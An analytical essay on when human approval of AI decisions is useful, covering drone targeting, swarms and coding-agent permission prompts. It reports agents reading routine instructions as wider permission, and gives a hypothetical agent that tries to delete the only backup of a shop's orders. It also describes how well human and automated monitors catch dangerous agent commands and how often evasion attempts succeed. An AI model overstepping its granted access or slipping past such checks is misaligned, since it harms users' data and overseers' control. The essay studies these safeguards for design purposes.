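Only one person in each drone's crew decides whether to attack. Suppose an army wants to make 1,000 drone strikes in an hour, and each drone keeps its crew for the whole hour. With today's crews, it would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. If software did all the flying, watching and preparing, the army would need nine commanders if they spent 30 seconds on each decision, or 84 if they spent five minutes. Requests arrive in bunches, so it would need two or three times as many commanders to avoid queues, but even 250 would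 be a small fraction of the number of people needed with today's crews.

Extra reviewers would also be cheap compared with the equipment. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027. A thousand extra reviewers at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, less than half a percent of that request. Money is therefore a poor reason for leaving them out, though training them would take time and a war could start before they were ready.

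The requirement is harder to apply to swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. If the enemy shoots down the drone approaching a radar, another can take over within seconds. A commander who had to approve each reassignment would slow the swarm down for little benefit. The commander could instead approve a list of ten particular radars, forbid more than ten attacks, and let the swarm assign a drone to each radar. A person would then have chosen every target, even though nobody knew beforehand which drone would hit it.

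This does not work if the swarm has to find its own targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the law treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision, while a swarm's behaviour emerges from many drones and sensors interacting. A cap on attacks would at least limit the damage from a shared mistake, since drones running the same software will probably all make the same error, such as identifying tractors as tanks.

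### Approving what a software agent does

The best figures on human approval come from software agents, because they ask for it so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before running a command that might change or delete something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

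An approval rate of 97 percent is consistent with careful review, since most commands are harmless. To measure attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

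Human approval would have added very little to that check. The testers stopped six commands that the software let through, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent.

The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic does not report the test's false alarm rate, and software that blocked every command would have caught 100 percent. The company sells the agent and benefits when people let it run longer. The check initially missed 12 percent of a separate set of attacks designed to get past it, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

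Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many people had already stopped approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had moved from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", supervising and stepping in when needed. In August, Anthropic made the automated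 check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

There are two main alternatives to approving every action. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to move customer records to a new database, a job that takes 300 actions. At the 212th, the agent runs short of disk space and tries to delete an old backup that holds the only copy of last year's orders.

| What the shopkeeper does | Time it takes | What happens to the backup |
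|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | 50 minutes, at ten seconds each | The request to delete it appears, but after 211 others |
| Approves a plan | Perhaps five minutes | The plan does not mention it, because the agent had not yet run short of space |
| Sets limits in advance | Perhaps ten minutes, once | The agent's account cannot delete backups, so the attempt fails |

To set a limit that protects the backup, the shopkeeper only had to know that the backup was valuable, not foresee a shortage of disk space. This is an advantage over the plan, which would have had to account for the shortage in advance. But the shopkeeper did have to remember the backup, and limits don't stop an agent from doing the wrong job within them. A plan is a better check on that, because a person can see in it how the agent has interpreted the job.

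A person should probably approve the plan and limit the agent's access, and the agent should ask again before it departs from the plan or does something it cannot undo. The person then gets a few important questions instead of 300 trivial ones. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that, in its own use, confining the agent to approved folders and network connections had cut permission requests by 84 percent. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

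Limits work best when they don't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them wider permission. If an agent's account cannot delete backups, a misreading like this won't let the agent delete them.

### If the other side removes its operators

Even a workable limit may slow a system somewhat, and in war an enemy might not accept the same delay. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. CSIS sees competition as a reason to move faster, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

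The argument is right that delay is harmful, because an army that first meets autonomous drones in a major war will have to learn about them while losing people. But CSIS itself proposes experimenting in training and exercises and evaluating how the systems fail. An army can do all of that without letting a drone choose human targets in combat.

To justify removing American operators because Russia is removing its own, someone would have to show that Russia gains an important advantage by doing so and that copying it is the best reply. There is little public evidence for either claim. Nobody has published a comparison between the Bakhmut drones and human pilots, and the Zaporizhzhia drone appears to have hit the wrong target. Russia could be making a mistake. Even if it isn't, interceptors, decoys or cable-guided drones may be a better reply to a swarm than a similar swarm.

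Air defence against fast missiles does need automation, but it needs it whether or not the enemy has automated anything.

If both sides remove their operators, the advantage may cancel out while the errors remain, which is the usual argument for a treaty. Such a treaty would be difficult to verify, because a drone that waits for a person can have the same camera, computer and explosive as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one kind into the other overnight. States may therefore find it easier to check physical requirements, such as a working antenna, than a promise about who decides.

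A government's duty to spare civilians still applies when its enemy ignores that duty. A government that expects its enemy to cheat may therefore have to accept some military disadvantage, as it already does when it refuses to bomb a hospital.

### Measuring errors at the same pace

Most comparisons in this dispute are between a slow review by a person and a fast decision by software, which differ both in who decides and in how long the decision takes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare error rates with and without human approval at the same speed.

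For targeting, researchers could compare three arrangements by having each process the same 1,000 old target files in a day, including 20 for buildings that have since become schools or clinics. In the first, the software would decide alone. In the second, one team member at a time would approve its choices, with 86 seconds per file. In the third, 20 people working at once would share the files, with 29 minutes per file and access to recent pictures. The researchers would count the wrong targets approved and the valid ones that people refused. They would then repeat the test at 300 files a day and add moving targets to count how many escape during a longer review.

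Suppose the software passed all 20 wrong targets, the hurried reviewers passed 18 and the unhurried ones passed six. Human approval would then be worth keeping, and the army would need more reviewers or a slower pace. If the unhurried reviewers also passed 18, they would be more useful updating the list of protected places and setting limits before the attack.

Tests of drones would have to jam every design at the same strength. Researchers could compare a piloted drone, one that locks on to a target a pilot has chosen, and one that searches for targets by itself. The targets could be decoy vehicles, and heated dummies in place of people. Researchers should record how often the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target. If that is rare, because most jamming affects only the last few hundred metres of the flight, lock-on would solve most of the problem while leaving the choice of target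 to the pilot.

The test for software agents would cost the least to run. Anthropic has measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Users also reject 39 percent of plans, but those rejections may mostly reflect taste, such as a preference for a different programming library. Researchers could plant a dangerous step in some plans and record how many people notice it, how many safe plans they refuse and how long they take. They could give other people the same step as the 212th request in a session. If people caught most of the dangerous plans and hardly any of the commands, an agent should ask one careful question at the start and interrupt far less often after that.
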